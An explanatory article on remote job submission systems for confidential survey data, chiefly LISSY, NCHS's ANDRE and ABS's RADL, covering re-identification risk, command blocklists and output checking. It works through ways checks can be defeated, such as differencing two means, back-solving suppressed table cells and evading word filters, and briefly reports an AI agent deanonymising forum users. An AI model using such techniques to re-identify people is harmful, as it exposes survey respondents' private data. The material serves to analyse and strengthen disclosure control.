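# Remote job submission systems for confidential microdata, from LISSY onward

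## How remote job submission works and why it was needed

Remote job submission, which statisticians also call remote execution, lets researchers analyse confidential data without seeing them. The researcher writes a program and sends it to the organisation that holds the data. The organisation checks the program, runs it on its own computer and returns only the results. A "job" is one submitted program together with its run. The Luxembourg Income Study, an archive of household income surveys from many countries, has given access this way since 1987 through its LISSY system, and a number of statistical offices and research institutes have built their own systems.

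AI developers have a similar problem. Outside researchers want to run code on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model), but the developers do not want to give out a copy. Utrecht University's *Code-to-data (one data provider)* gives control over copies, intellectual property and files too big to transfer as reasons for moving code to data, and these reasons also apply to checkpoints.

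### Why removing names does not make data anonymous

Microdata are data with one record for each person, household or firm. A record from an income survey might hold a household's district, size, occupations and earnings. Before giving outside researchers access to such a file, the statistical office deletes names, addresses and identity numbers. The remaining details can still identify people, because few people share the same combination of ordinary facts.

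Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) estimated from 1990 census figures that 87% of Americans were probably unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth. To show how a match would work, Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave those three facts with each voter's name. Hospital records in circulation at the time gave the same facts with a diagnosis. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays gave 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%.

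Some disclosure-control specialists and companies dispute that a match proves much. Most research files are samples, so the one matching record may belong to someone else with the same characteristics. In *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005), the National Research Council found this somewhat reassuring and considered a match to a small survey unlikely to be unique in the population.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match between a record and a person is to be correct, even when the file covers only 1% of the population. They tested it on William Weld, the Massachusetts governor whose medical records Sweeney had identified by ZIP code, sex and birth date. The match had a 77% chance of being correct based on those three facts,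 and adding the number of Weld's children would have raised it to 99.8%. Fifteen demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Sampling therefore protects people less well when records contain many attributes, as the records researchers want usually do.

The skill and labour needed to re-identify people used to be a further barrier. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), classic linkage attacks took expertise, custom engineering and a lot of labour, and AI agents can reduce the need for these. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an agent re-identify users of the forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, which would take a human investigator hours. Survey files contain no such text, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does weaken the old assumption that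 hardly anybody would go to the trouble of re-identifying respondents.

Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013*, research data still count as confidential after names are removed if they allow indirect identification.

### Why researchers still need the records

An office could avoid all this by publishing only tables, but researchers could then answer only the questions that the office had foreseen. One of the National Research Council's examples is how a change in the age of eligibility for Social Security would affect retirement across occupations and regions. Answering that requires each person's occupation, region, age and work history, preferably over several years. Separate tables of retirement by occupation and by region are not enough, because they don't show where the people in each occupation live.

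Detail matters too. When the US Census Bureau proposed to coarsen its public file of census records, for instance by cutting 244 industry groups to 70 and 393 language categories to 83, the Minnesota Population Center helped to survey 1,006 users of such records. They described hundreds of ongoing projects that they would have to abandon. (Users have an obvious interest in saying so, but the number of projects is hard to wave away.)

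The features that make records useful also make them identifiable. The National Research Council listed fine geography, repeated interviews with the same people, extreme values, many variables per person and complete coverage of a population. If an office removes all of these, the file is safe but leaves researchers little to study.

### Four ways of giving access

| Mode | What the user sees | What the holder has to trust |
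|---|---|---|
| Public file | Every record in the file, with detail removed | That nobody can undo the protection, now or later |
| On-site room | Detailed records, on a screen in a guarded room | The researcher's discretion, and the check on results |
| Remote job submission | Results only | The checks on programs and results |
| Remote desktop access | Detailed records, on a screen at the researcher's workplace | The researcher, anyone else who can see the screen, and the check on results |

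Public files are the oldest and simplest of the four. For its public census samples, the US Census Bureau swaps a small number of records between neighbouring areas, cuts off extreme values and identifies no area with fewer than about 100,000 people, according to the National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025). Eurostat's *Microdata Access* says the European equivalents are not very useful for science and that people often use them for training or testing. The method hardly works for firms, because a large company is easy to recognise from its size and industry. A public file also cannot be recalled if a new outside database later makes matching easier.

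On-site rooms are the other extreme. The United States has 37, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page. Cameras monitor the rooms, and the terminals only display work running on a server in Maryland, according to the bureau's *Secure Research Environment*. Under the bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), researchers take on a sworn status, with the same lifelong duty of confidentiality as the bureau's staff and the same penalties for disclosure, fines of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. Nobody may take out even a handwritten note until the bureau has cleared it.

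Researchers have to travel to the centres and wait for approval. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, reports that researchers find the journey a serious problem even in a country as small as the Netherlands. In the early 2000s, economics projects at the US centres waited an average of seven months for approval.

Remote desktop access keeps the data on the holder's guarded server but does not require the researcher to work in a guarded room. The researcher logs in over an encrypted connection from a university office and works with the records as if on site, but receives only images of the screen and cannot copy the data to a local disk. Because the researcher could still photograph the screen, the holder relies on vetting and contracts. sdcTools recommends that the researcher's institute sign as well, so that the holder can threaten to ban the whole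 institute.

With remote job submission, researchers don't see the records on a screen, so they can't photograph them. Utrecht University calls this the "Blind" version of access, and calls working directly with the data the "Tinker" version. Data holders often reduce the detail in the file as well. The National Research Council described the US systems of its day as usually offering more detail than public files but less than secure data rooms. Because researchers can't scroll through the data to find out why a result looks odd, they have to guess from the output what to try next.

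### One job from start to finish

Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) runs one such system, a web application for users of its labour-market data. *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)* describes the procedure. The researcher first debugs the program on a test file, which contains artificial or sample data with the same structure as the real file, because a missing comma in a submitted job can waste a full wait for results. IAB staff do not correct errors, and a job that crashes still counts towards the researcher's submission limit.

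Researchers then submit their code, by email in simpler systems and through a web page in IAB's. The Hungarian Central Statistical Office (HCSO) also accepts a specification of the analysis instead of code, according to its *Remote execution*.

The holder then makes the input check, in which software or a member of staff looks through the program for anything that would put individual records into the results. An obvious example is a command that prints records, such as "list" in the statistics package Stata or "print" in SAS. sdcTools gives a less obvious example, printing the residuals of a regression. A residual is a person's actual value minus the value that the regression predicts from that person's characteristics. Anyone who has the regression formula and knows those characteristics can compute the prediction and add the residual to get the actual value.

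Software can screen submitted commands with a blocklist, which forbids the commands it names and lets everything else run, or an allowlist, which permits only the commands it names. A blocklist leaves researchers nearly the whole statistics package, but it also lets through any command that its writers forgot to forbid or that the vendor adds in the next version. If an allowlist omits a command, researchers can't run analyses that need it, but the omission doesn't expose confidential data.

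Neither list is easy to write. Even a basic command like Stata's "summarize" can reveal confidential data, because by default it prints the smallest and largest values along with the mean, and each may be one household's figure.

If the program passes, it runs on the real file and produces a listing, the printed output of the job. Checkers then review the listing. They need to know how many people each number is based on, and the research data centres of German official statistics require the researcher to supply this. According to sdcTools, the program must print the unweighted number of cases for every result, and if it reports a subgroup alongside the total, it must also report the remaining cases.

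The holder returns the results only after that, and IAB does so in two ways. For drafts, jobs start automatically and software censors the output. The only command IAB names as currently censored is "list". The researcher can read the results on screen but may not download, copy or photograph them. For a paper or talk, the researcher submits the job again in a second mode, and staff review the output before releasing it for download.

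Most statistical runs lead nowhere, but according to sdcTools, an office that checks output by hand cannot know in advance which runs will matter, so it has to check them all. The International Household Survey Network's *Alternatives to microdata sharing* lists job submission among the approaches that are typically costly and technically demanding. The split spares IAB's staff from checking drafts, but IAB has to trust researchers not to photograph them.

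### A worked example with six households

Suppose a survey file holds these six invented households, with the names already gone.

| Household | District | Persons | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 1 | €21,000 |
| 2 | North | 4 | €38,000 |
| 3 | North | 2 | €30,000 |
| 4 | South | 3 | €40,000 |
| 5 | South | 7 | €52,000 |
| 6 | South | 2 | €29,000 |

If a researcher submits the command "list", the system would return the whole table, but an input check can easily catch the command by name. The command "mean income" might return €35,000, from which an outsider can learn almost nothing about any one household.

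Now the researcher submits "mean income if persons == 7". A check on command names lets this through because "mean" is permitted. The result is €52,000, the exact income of household 5, so a neighbour who knows of a family of seven in the survey can learn what it earns. The problem can be detected from the number of cases behind the result, which is one, but that number is available only after the program has run.

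The output check could also catch the "list" job, and with six records it would. But a tired checker may miss a few stray values in a listing of several hundred pages, and blocking the command before it runs takes less work.

The usual safeguard against disclosure from small groups is a minimum group size. In *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, Ritchie (2023) says that three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, because in a group of two, either household can double the mean and subtract its own income to learn the other's. Most organisations use five or ten to be safer. With a minimum of ten, even the mean over all six households could not be released.

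Even when a group is large enough, its mean can reveal roughly what one household earns if that household earns far more than the rest. Suppose household 5 earned €2,000,000. The mean over all six would be about €359,667. Household 4, the second richest, could multiply that by six and subtract its own €40,000 to get €2,118,000, which is within 6% of household 5's income. Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020), in *Understanding output checking*, describe a test for such dominance, in which the sum of all values except the two largest must reach a set percentage of the largest. Here the other four households' incomes sum to €118,000, or 5.9% of €2,000,000, so the mean would fail at a threshold of 10%.

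Two results that are harmless separately can also reveal a household's income when combined. With the original incomes, the mean is €31,600 over the five households with fewer than seven persons and €35,000 over all six households. Both means pass a minimum of five households. But six times €35,000 minus five times €31,600 is €52,000, which is again the income of household 5.

Green and colleagues call this kind of disclosure unsolvable in theory, because the difference between a new result and any past or future one could reveal confidential information. Comparing a new result with each of N earlier ones takes N checks, and comparing it with every pair takes on the order of N². Offices settle for checking a reasonable subset, such as recent results by the same researcher. IAB forbids such back-calculation and withdraws a project's draft results once the researcher submits a job for publication.

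A determined researcher could still spread the two queries over months, or disguise an individual record as a statistic. Ritchie acknowledges that output checking does not try to stop this. Checkers look for poor statistics and honest mistakes, because deliberate falsification probably cannot be detected and the vetting of users should already have excluded anyone who would attempt it. Job submission therefore relies on trust as well, and the people who run these systems argued for a long time about how far limits on commands can replace that trust.

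## How the Luxembourg Income Study built and runs LISSY

### Why the data had to stay in Luxembourg

Timothy Smeeding, Lee Rainwater and Gaston Schaber founded the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) in 1983 with a team of European researchers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Luxembourg Income Study*. Each country's income survey defined income and households differently, so researchers had to do a great deal of recoding before they could compare poverty in, for example, Sweden and Canada. LIS offered to collect the surveys, convert them to common definitions once for everybody, and let researchers analyse the converted files.

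LIS first had to persuade governments to send household income survey records abroad. Smeeding, Jesuit and Alkemade (2002) recall in *The LIS/LES Project Databank* that only a handful of countries routinely let academics use such records in the early 1980s. By their account, the project settled in Luxembourg partly because the country had the strongest data protection laws in the OECD. LIS also assured governments that it would not distribute the data outside Luxembourg, and it planned to store and use the records on the Luxembourg government's own computers.

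Besides privacy, some countries had a financial reason to keep copies from spreading. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom sold their survey data to recover costs, and a free copy in a foreign archive would presumably have hurt sales. Whatever the motive, much of the data came with a ban on redistribution and copying. Coder (2000), in *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study*, gives this ban as the reason LIS restricts access to its remote system.

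The promise meant that researchers would have to travel to Luxembourg to use the data. Few were likely to make the trip every time they wanted to run a regression, and without users the recoding would have been wasted. According to Rowland's (2003) survey for a US National Academy of Sciences workshop, *An Examination of Monitored, Remote Microdata Access Systems*, LIS accepted programs on diskette from 1983 and sent the results back the same way. In 1987 it switched to email over BITNET and EARN, two linked academic networks that connected university computers in North America and Europe.

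Rainwater and Smeeding (1988), in *The Luxembourg Income Study*, counted some 588 universities worldwide on these networks and their Canadian partner, NETNORTH. They saw that a single central store would let its staff get to know the data thoroughly and give governments the confidentiality guarantees they demanded before releasing official income statistics. Its drawbacks were time, cost and the users' distance from the data. They thought that email largely resolved this conflict, and that the remaining difficulty was finding somebody to pay for the service.

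Not every data provider accepted the guarantee. In 1994 LIS started a sister project for labour force surveys, which have larger samples than income surveys and more detail about each person's job. Some countries refused to let these files leave their territory, and by 2002 the sister project had data from 16 countries, compared with 26 for the income surveys. LIS also spent five years asking Eurostat for its European household panel, without success.

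Countries that lent data sent LIS the full file, and LIS extracted a limited set of variables, converted them and returned the result for checking. Smeeding and colleagues write that many countries then capped the highest recorded incomes or removed geographic detail before they let researchers use the data. This matters for judging LISSY because some of the protection was already in the files before anybody submitted a job.

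### From email to listing

Schouten and Cigrang's *Remote Access Systems for Statistical Analysis of Microdata* (2003) uses LIS as its worked example, and Rowland quotes the paper's description of the software. The central component was a mail router called the Post Office, which handled each job from arrival to reply.

Users can still submit jobs by email as well as through a newer web interface. According to LIS's *How to* page on email, the message must be in plain text, with a four-line header giving the user ID, password, statistics package and database. The program follows in the body of the message because LISSY does not accept attachments. If the header contains an error, LISSY does not run the program and sends back an error message.

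Results go only to the email address the user registered with LIS, even if the job came from another address. This is a sensible precaution because the password travels in the body of an ordinary email. Anyone who intercepted it could submit jobs by email in the user's name but would not receive the listings. The web interface seems to weaken this precaution, since the same user ID and password give access to the listings there.

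The program differs from one the researcher would run at home mainly in how it opens files. According to LIS's *Job Submission* guide, each file has a short alias, such as "lu10h" for the household file of Luxembourg in 2010. Stata users put a dollar sign before the alias and SAS users put an ampersand, and LISSY replaces the alias with the file's full location. Researchers can therefore load any file they are entitled to use without knowing where it is on the server.

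The next step is the input check. In 2003, the Post Office searched each program for illegal commands and for forbidden sequences and combinations of commands and variables. Combinations matter because a command may be harmless with one variable but reveal records with another.

In 2003 the Post Office returned a failed job with a message explaining the violation. Today, according to LIS, the system moves a suspicious job to a secure area, notifies the user that it has been "set for review", and holds it there until a staff member has looked at it. LIS does not give a reason for the change. An explanation helps honest users fix mistakes, but a dishonest user can learn from it which wordings the filter catches and keep rewording the job until it gets through. Holding the job lets staff see each failed attempt. It also makes honest users wait for an unstated time, and LIS asks them not to resubmit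 the job in the meantime.

A job that passes joins a queue, and the Post Office sends it to one of several computers that run programs unattended. After the job runs, the Post Office checks the size and contents of the listing. If both are acceptable, it emails the results automatically. Otherwise, it puts the listing in a queue for staff to review.

Most LISSY jobs pass both checks without a person reading them, unlike jobs in systems where staff approve every result.

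### What the forbidden commands would do

LIS publishes a blocklist of commands that users should leave out of their jobs.

| Command | Package | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| print | SAS, SPSS | Prints individual records |
| list | Stata | Prints individual records |
| type | Stata | Prints the contents of a file |
| dir, ls | Stata | Show which files are in a folder |
| pwd, cd | Stata | Show the current folder, or move to another |
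| erase, rm, rmdir | Stata | Delete files or folders |
| NOXWAIT, NOXSYNC | SAS | Let SAS run operating system commands without pausing |

Filtering even the record-printing commands takes some care. Stata accepts "l" as short for "list", so a filter has to recognise both. In SAS, a crude text search for the forbidden word PRINT would also block NOPRINT, a harmless option that suppresses output.

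The other commands act on the server and its files. Statistics packages can read, write and delete files, which researchers routinely do on their own computers. On a shared server, "erase" could destroy a survey file or another user's results. With "dir", "ls", "pwd" and "cd", a user could explore the server and find out where LIS keeps its files, which users don't need to know because they can use the aliases. Those files might include the original surveys, since LIS asks countries for permission to keep unconverted copies for correcting errors, though there is no indication that it keeps them on the same machine.

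"Type" belongs to both kinds. If it were allowed, a program could write the records to a text file and then print that file without using the word "list".

LISSY forbids two SAS options, NOXWAIT and NOXSYNC, which makes it harder to reach the operating system from an unattended job. The SAS command X passes an instruction to the operating system. On Windows, SAS then normally waits until somebody closes the window in which the instruction ran. LISSY jobs run with nobody at the keyboard, so a job that used X in the normal way would get stuck. NOXWAIT removes the need for a person to close the window, and NOXSYNC lets SAS carry on before the instruction has finished.

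X itself is not on the published list, and neither is the SPSS command LIST, which prints records much as Stata's does. The real filter probably covers more than the list, because LIS presents the list as advice on how to avoid a review and also tells users of every package to avoid any syntax that could print variables. If the filter blocks only what is on the list, these omissions are gaps of a kind common in blocklists.

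### Where command names are not enough

LIS later added R, which it announced in *A fourth statistical package now offered*. Forbidding commands by name doesn't work well in R, because a user can print a table by typing only the table's name. The user made up that name, so there is no command name to forbid.

LIS lists no forbidden commands for R. Instead, R programs on its system load data through a special function called read.LIS, and LIS has changed the syntax for producing output, citing its security procedures. This design makes sense because the filter has less to check if results can leave only through a few functions that LIS controls.

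LIS also offers lissyrtools, a package of ready-made R functions. According to LIS's documentation, one of them computes and prints an indicator such as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for a whole set of surveys at once. Researchers who use only these functions are working from something close to an allowlist, but they can still write ordinary R.

Frequency tables cause a different problem because they list every value of a variable and the number of records that have it. For the district variable in the six-household example above, the table would show three households in North and three in South, which is harmless. For income, it would have six rows (€21,000, €29,000, €30,000 and so on), each with a count of one, which reproduces the income column in sorted order. Real incomes also take so many values that many households would have their own row.

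LIS forbids frequencies on continuous variables for this reason. A filter cannot enforce the rule by blocking the frequency command, because the same command is acceptable for a variable such as district. It needs a list of the continuous variables, or a way to detect the resulting tables in the output listing. The forbidden combinations of commands and variables in the 2003 description would be a suitable way to enforce the rule.

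The length of a listing is a much cruder signal. LIS says that excessive length is the most common reason for holding a listing back. A printout of a survey with 5,000 households would run to at least 5,000 lines, while a regression usually fits on a page, so length separates wholesale copying from most real work. Length doesn't help detect the disclosure of a single household's income, which takes up one line.

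LIS advises users whose listings are held to split the program into several shorter jobs, combine fewer surveys in one run and switch off the package's running commentary. This is reasonable for an honest user, and LIS is also worried about congestion. But a dishonest user could follow the same advice to split a long printout into short pieces, so the limit on length works only if the other checks detect the pieces.

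Graphs are harder still to check. LISSY emails its listings as plain text, which software can scan easily, but users can also download graphs as image files from the web interface. A newsletter from LIS (2020) demonstrates the feature with charts of summary statistics, but the R example in LIS's job submission guide is a scatterplot of wages against years of education from the 2010 Luxembourg survey. It draws one dot for each person, so anybody can read the highest earner's approximate wage off the axis. The Stata example next to it avoids this problem by drawing only the fitted line. A text scan would not catch the difference, and LIS evidently considers the scatterplot acceptable, perhaps because the picture is imprecise and the dots have no names attached.

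Users could also get around restrictions on commands by uploading their own files. A researcher with a file of named people and their ages, occupations and districts could match it to the survey inside LISSY, much as Sweeney matched voters to hospital records. Rowland reports that LIS accepted no user files in 2003. LIS now accepts them on request, after staff review them.

LIS backs up its filters by threatening to revoke LISSY access for users who try to view or print individual records. This penalty is much milder than the prison terms that researchers in the US Census Bureau's rooms face, but many LIS users have built their research on these data and could not get them in comparable form elsewhere. LIS can also exclude users when their registration comes up for renewal each year. In 2003, users had to submit a research proposal and sign a contract and a confidentiality pledge before sending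 their first job.

### How many people used it, and how long they waited

The system grew steadily in its first fifteen years. The figures come from the descriptions published in 2002 and 2003 and from two grant records of the US National Science Foundation, which paid for American participation.

| Period | Reported membership or use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 14 member countries | National Science Foundation |
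| 1994 | 20 member countries, over 260 researchers | National Science Foundation |
| 2001 to mid-2003 | 213 users and 36,280 jobs a year on average | Rowland |
| 2002 | Over 400 users in 30 countries | Smeeding and colleagues |

The last two rows look inconsistent. Rowland counted people who submitted jobs in a given year, and the figure of 400 may include everyone who had registered, which would explain most of the gap.

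Rowland's numbers are the most informative because they include job counts. They average about 100 jobs a day, or about 170 a year for each active user. American researchers submitted 28% of the jobs. LIS published a little over 45 working papers in 2002, so there were roughly 800 jobs for every paper, though this somewhat overstates the ratio because users also publish elsewhere. The ratio fits the earlier observation that most statistical runs produce no useful result.

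The number of jobs also explains why LIS automated its checks. At five minutes per job, manual checking would have taken about 3,000 hours a year, close to two full-time posts, and LIS had one full-time person on its help desk. A consortium of national science foundations might have been able to afford two posts, but the service would have been far worse. LISSY ran around the clock for users on several continents, whereas two people would not have checked jobs at night or at weekends.

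The main benefit of automation is speed. In 2003 results came back within minutes, depending on the size of the job, the number of other jobs and the number of servers running. LIS still promises results "usually within minutes". This matters because researchers cannot see the data and have to learn from each listing what to try next. If each answer takes five minutes, a researcher can try a dozen versions of a model in an afternoon. If each takes two days, the same work would take almost a month.

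The promise applies only to jobs that pass the checks. LIS says only that jobs set for review may take some time. Unfortunately, it also doesn't publish the share of jobs set for review, which would show how often the filter stops honest work.

Test files reduce wasted runs. LIS provides downloadable samples on which users can debug their programs locally, and warns them not to draw conclusions from the numbers. According to LIS's *Major Update*, version 0.2.0 of lissyrtools includes sample data, so R users can develop a complete analysis on their own computers before submitting anything.

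Researchers who have no copy of the data can't rerun an old analysis after LIS revises the underlying survey dataset, unless they can get the earlier version. LIS has kept earlier versions of revised datasets since 2019. Users who need one to replicate published results or answer a journal's reviewers can apply for access for up to two weeks.

By 2003 other organisations were also using LISSY. The German Institute for Economic Research in Berlin used it for its household panel, and a project of Eurostat and the London School of Economics used it for Eurostat data. Schouten and Cigrang wrote that Statistics Netherlands and other statistical institutes wanted something similar. Smeeding and colleagues had conceded a year earlier that the arrangement was by some standards "backward", but Gornick (2014), in *Luxembourg Income Study*, still called LISSY LIS's signature system. In November 2025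 LIS also joined the SafePod Network of secure rooms in the United Kingdom.

### The claim of no risk

In 2002 Smeeding and colleagues recommended LIS to statistical offices as a way of giving access "with no risk of violating the confidentiality and privacy of survey respondents". Smeeding made the same claim in *The LIS/LES Project* (2002), a paper based on a talk in Tokyo, while explaining why Japan should join. The readers were potential lenders of data, so the claim was probably partly promotional.

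LIS seems to have had no publicly known breach in more than forty years of operation. That is a good record, but its strength as evidence of security depends on whether anyone would have noticed a breach.

A leak through LISSY would probably leave none of the traces that may follow the theft of a database, such as a strange login, a large transfer or a file for sale. Suppose a researcher asks for the mean income of widowed farmers under 40 in one region, and the survey contains only one. The listing would show a mean, the log would show an ordinary job, and the file would be unchanged. The researcher might not realise that the mean was one person's income, and the farmer would never hear about it. LIS could prevent this by setting a minimum group size. Its published rules for jobs do not include one, although the scan of the listing may apply an unpublished limit.

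Leaks that come from combining two listings are even harder to see, because each listing is harmless by itself. Rowland found that neither LISSY nor any other system in the survey automatically compared a user's results with earlier ones. Cigrang and Schouten had looked into such checks and concluded that fully evaluating multiple queries might be too complex, slow or restrictive.

With 36,280 jobs a year, LIS would have to compare about 658 million pairs of jobs. If it compared only jobs by the same user, and every user submitted the average of 170, there would still be about 3 million pairs. A computer can make 3 million comparisons, but one listing may hold hundreds of numbers, and comparing only each user's own jobs would miss disclosures that two users could make by sharing results. Gomatam, Karr and colleagues (2003), who were studying servers of this kind at about the same time, wrote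 that they are not free from the risk of disclosure, especially when several queries interact.

The claim is therefore too strong, though it is much more convincing for wholesale copying. A user who wanted all the records in a survey would have to get them past a command filter and a length limit, probably in many pieces, under a registered name and with staff looking at failed attempts. The filters that LIS describes offer much less assurance for a single household's income.

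Such leaks would probably have done little harm. Some of the files were already public. The American data in 2003, for example, came from the Current Population Survey, which anybody could download. Many other files had capped incomes and little geographic detail. An attacker would also have needed to know that a particular person was in the sample, and nearly all the users were academics with no obvious interest in a stranger's income. These facts probably protected respondents as much as the software did, and an organisation that copied LISSY for more detailed files would not have had the same protection.

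LIS could partly test its own record. Rowland reports that LISSY generates usage logs, and the web interface archives each user's past job requests. If LIS retains the programs, its staff could search them for conditions that single out one household, rerun the suspicious ones and count how many records each number was based on. They could also register a test user and try to extract a known record. LIS does not appear to have published either kind of test.

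## Statistical offices in the United States, Australia and Canada filter commands, 1990s to 2012

Rowland concluded in 2003 that LISSY had become a model for many of the systems that statistical offices built later, whether or not their designers knew it. Three offices with much the same aim restricted different things. The US National Center for Health Statistics let researchers use most of the SAS language but banned certain words and censored the results. The Australian Bureau of Statistics relied heavily on removing detail from the files beforehand. Statistics Canada built an automatic system that at first produced only tables of totals.

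### ANDRE, a statistics package with words removed

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) runs large US health surveys, and its public files leave out details such as the respondent's county. In April 1998 it opened ANDRE (Analytic Data Research by Email), which let researchers use the more detailed files. They sent programs to NCHS's new Research Data Center (RDC) in Hyattsville, Maryland, and got the results back by email.

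RDC staff built a separate data file for each approved project and could merge in data the researcher supplied. They also provided a test file with made-up records. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Restricted Access Procedures*, ANDRE picked up the emailed job, validated the user, scanned the program for forbidden commands and made sure it opened only authorised files. It then ran the program and scanned the output.

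NCHS chose SAS because many researchers knew it and because its programs have enough structure for software to scan. It later added SUDAAN, a package for analysing surveys with complex samples. In 2012, users of Stata, SPSS or R still had to travel to a data centre, according to NCHS's *Access Modes*.

The blocklist in the RDC's *Disallowed SAS Functions, Statements and Procedures* is longer than LISSY's. These are its main entries.

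| Forbidden words | What they do in SAS |
|---|---|
| print, list, put, file, browse | Display records or write them out |
| obs, firstobs, first., last. | Pick out particular records |
| tabulate, report | Produce tables in a layout of the user's own design |
| iml | Starts a separate programming language for matrices |
| nofreq, nocum, nocol | Leave counts or percentages out of a table |
| & and % | Run macros, which write program text automatically |
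| copy, append, rename and others, within one procedure | Manage stored data files |

Some of these commands print no records. "Firstobs" and "obs" tell SAS where in the file to start and stop reading, so a user could set both to 57 and ask for the mean income of record 57. NCHS banned "tabulate" and "iml" partly because they can produce unstructured output that software cannot easily scan. The ban on "nofreq" probably had a similar purpose. If a user had left the counts out of a table, ANDRE could not have checked it for small counts.

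ANDRE rejected any program that contained a listed word, and the RDC made no exceptions because the system was automatic. This must have inconvenienced users. The symbol & also means "and" in SAS, so they had to spell the word out. They also could not use "first." and "last.", a standard way to find, for example, each woman's first pregnancy in a file with one record per pregnancy.

ANDRE rewrote some commands instead of rejecting the program. The SAS means procedure, like Stata's "summarize", normally includes the smallest and largest values in its output. *NCHS Research Data Center* (Gambhir and Harris 2003) reports that ANDRE changed the command to print only the number of cases, the mean and the standard deviation. ANDRE also banned "summary", which does nearly the same job as the means procedure and would have needed the same change.

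### What ANDRE removed from the results

Records could also get into the results when a program contained no forbidden word. SAS keeps a log of each run, which repeats the program and reports errors. Gambhir and Harris show a log from a job on the 1995 National Survey of Family Growth in which the user had compared a numeric variable with the letters "ab". SAS reported the error and, to help the user find it, printed the raw data for records where it occurred, each 13,064 characters long. ANDRE deleted these lines before it sent the log back.

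This was an innocent mistake, but anyone who knew about it could make it on purpose. An input check for record-printing commands would not flag the program.

ANDRE then checked for results based on too few people. NCHS's *Procedures and Costs for Use of the Research Data Center* (2004) gives the minimum as five observations, so ANDRE would have withheld the income of the seven-person household in the six-household example.

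In a simple list of counts, SAS prints a running total beside each row, so a reader could work out a single hidden count from the difference between the running totals before and after it. ANDRE therefore hid at least two neighbouring rows. In a table with rows and columns, it hid extra cells so that no row or column had only one hidden cell.

This method protected less than it seemed to. One of the tables Gambhir and Harris use to demonstrate it breaks down 2,366 cases by family size and family relationship code. The version below shows the two columns with gaps and combines the other six.

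| Relationship code | Size 2 | Size 8 | Other sizes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 19 | 2,093 | 2,206 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | 93 | 104 |
| 6 | hidden | hidden | 53 | 56 |
| Total | 95 | 32 | 2,239 | 2,366 |

The column for size 2 has a total of 95 and a visible count of 94, so its two hidden cells must be one and zero. If the single case has code 4, the row totals leave 10 for code 4 at size 8 and 3 for code 6. If it has code 6, they leave 11 and 2. There are no other solutions, so a reader can work out every hidden count to within one. (Little harm would come of it in this table, but a table of diagnoses by county could have the same pattern.)

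The weakness arises because ANDRE kept the totals of rows and columns with suppressed cells, which made the tables more useful but the missing values easier to work out. According to the 2004 procedures, RDC staff who checked printed tables by hand blacked out those totals too.

Another demonstration has a similar problem. ANDRE was supposed to remove extreme values from the output of a procedure that describes one variable in detail. In the "suppressed" example, the lists of the five lowest and five highest values are gone, but the minimum and maximum still appear in the percentile table higher up the page. The filter evidently covered only one of the places where the procedure prints these values.

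### Limits, staff and use

ANDRE stopped any job that ran for more than an hour or produced more than 1.5 megabytes of output. The 1995 family survey had 10,847 records and about 142 million characters, so copying the whole file would have taken around 95 jobs. But 1.5 megabytes could hold 138 characters about every respondent, enough for age, income, county and a few sensitive answers.

By 2012 each user could have only one job waiting. ANDRE deleted any further job without telling the sender, according to the RDC's *Remote Access*. According to the same page, output was limited to about 5 megabytes because most email systems could not handle more.

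Staff still reviewed some ANDRE jobs, so Gambhir and Harris exaggerate slightly when they call the system completely automated. During a user's first week, staff read every program and its output before release. After that they reviewed a random share of jobs, according to NCHS's *RDC Remote Access*, and Rowland reports that the output scan also sent them doubtful results. If they found a problem, they withheld the output and changed the filters. The random reviews seem particularly valuable because they could catch leaks that the filters were not written to detect.

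Results usually came back within a few hours. The service cost $500 a month for a file with fewer than 130,000 records and $1,000 for a larger one, plus $500 for each day staff spent preparing the data. A visit to the RDC cost $200 a day, so a month of remote access to a smaller file cost as much as two and a half days on site, excluding travel.

In its first five years ANDRE served 45 analysts and ran over 10,000 programs, or about 2,000 a year, while LISSY ran 36,280. The fee and slower replies may explain part of the difference, and LIS had a much wider international audience. In *Improving Access to and Confidentiality of Research Data* (2000), the National Research Council noted complaints about controlled remote access in general, including limited choice of software, delays and difficulty interacting with the data source. Still, by October 2008 more than half of all RDC researchers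 used remote access at some point in their projects.

Meyer (2015) still lists ANDRE among NCHS's access tools, but Russell (2022) does not.

### RADL, which could return thirty records

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) opened its Remote Access Data Laboratory (RADL) in April 2003. Users sent SAS or SPSS programs by email. By Rowland's account, ABS reviewed the output, using automatic triggers to flag results that needed a closer look. It also kept usage logs and planned sanctions for offenders. *Access Methods for United States Microdata* (Weinberg, Abowd and colleagues, 2007) lists the service as available eight hours a day, five days a week.

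Unlike LISSY and ANDRE, RADL let users download up to 30 individual records, to help researchers deal with outliers, values so unusual that they may be errors. For example, if one farmer's income had an extra zero that distorted a regression, a RADL user could look at the farmer's record and decide whether to leave it out.

ABS could take this risk because it had already altered the files. Since 1985 it had released "confidentialised unit record files", with detail reduced to make people hard to identify. Tam, Farley-Larmour and Gare (2009) describe three levels of detail. ABS sent out the least detailed files on CD-ROM, put more detailed ones on RADL, and kept the most detailed for a laboratory in its own offices. Laboratory users could not download any records, even though ABS supervised them more closely.

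Rowland does not say whether the ABS limit of 30 applied to each job separately. If it did, a user could have collected a survey of 3,000 people in 100 jobs, and the usage logs would have been the main defence against this.

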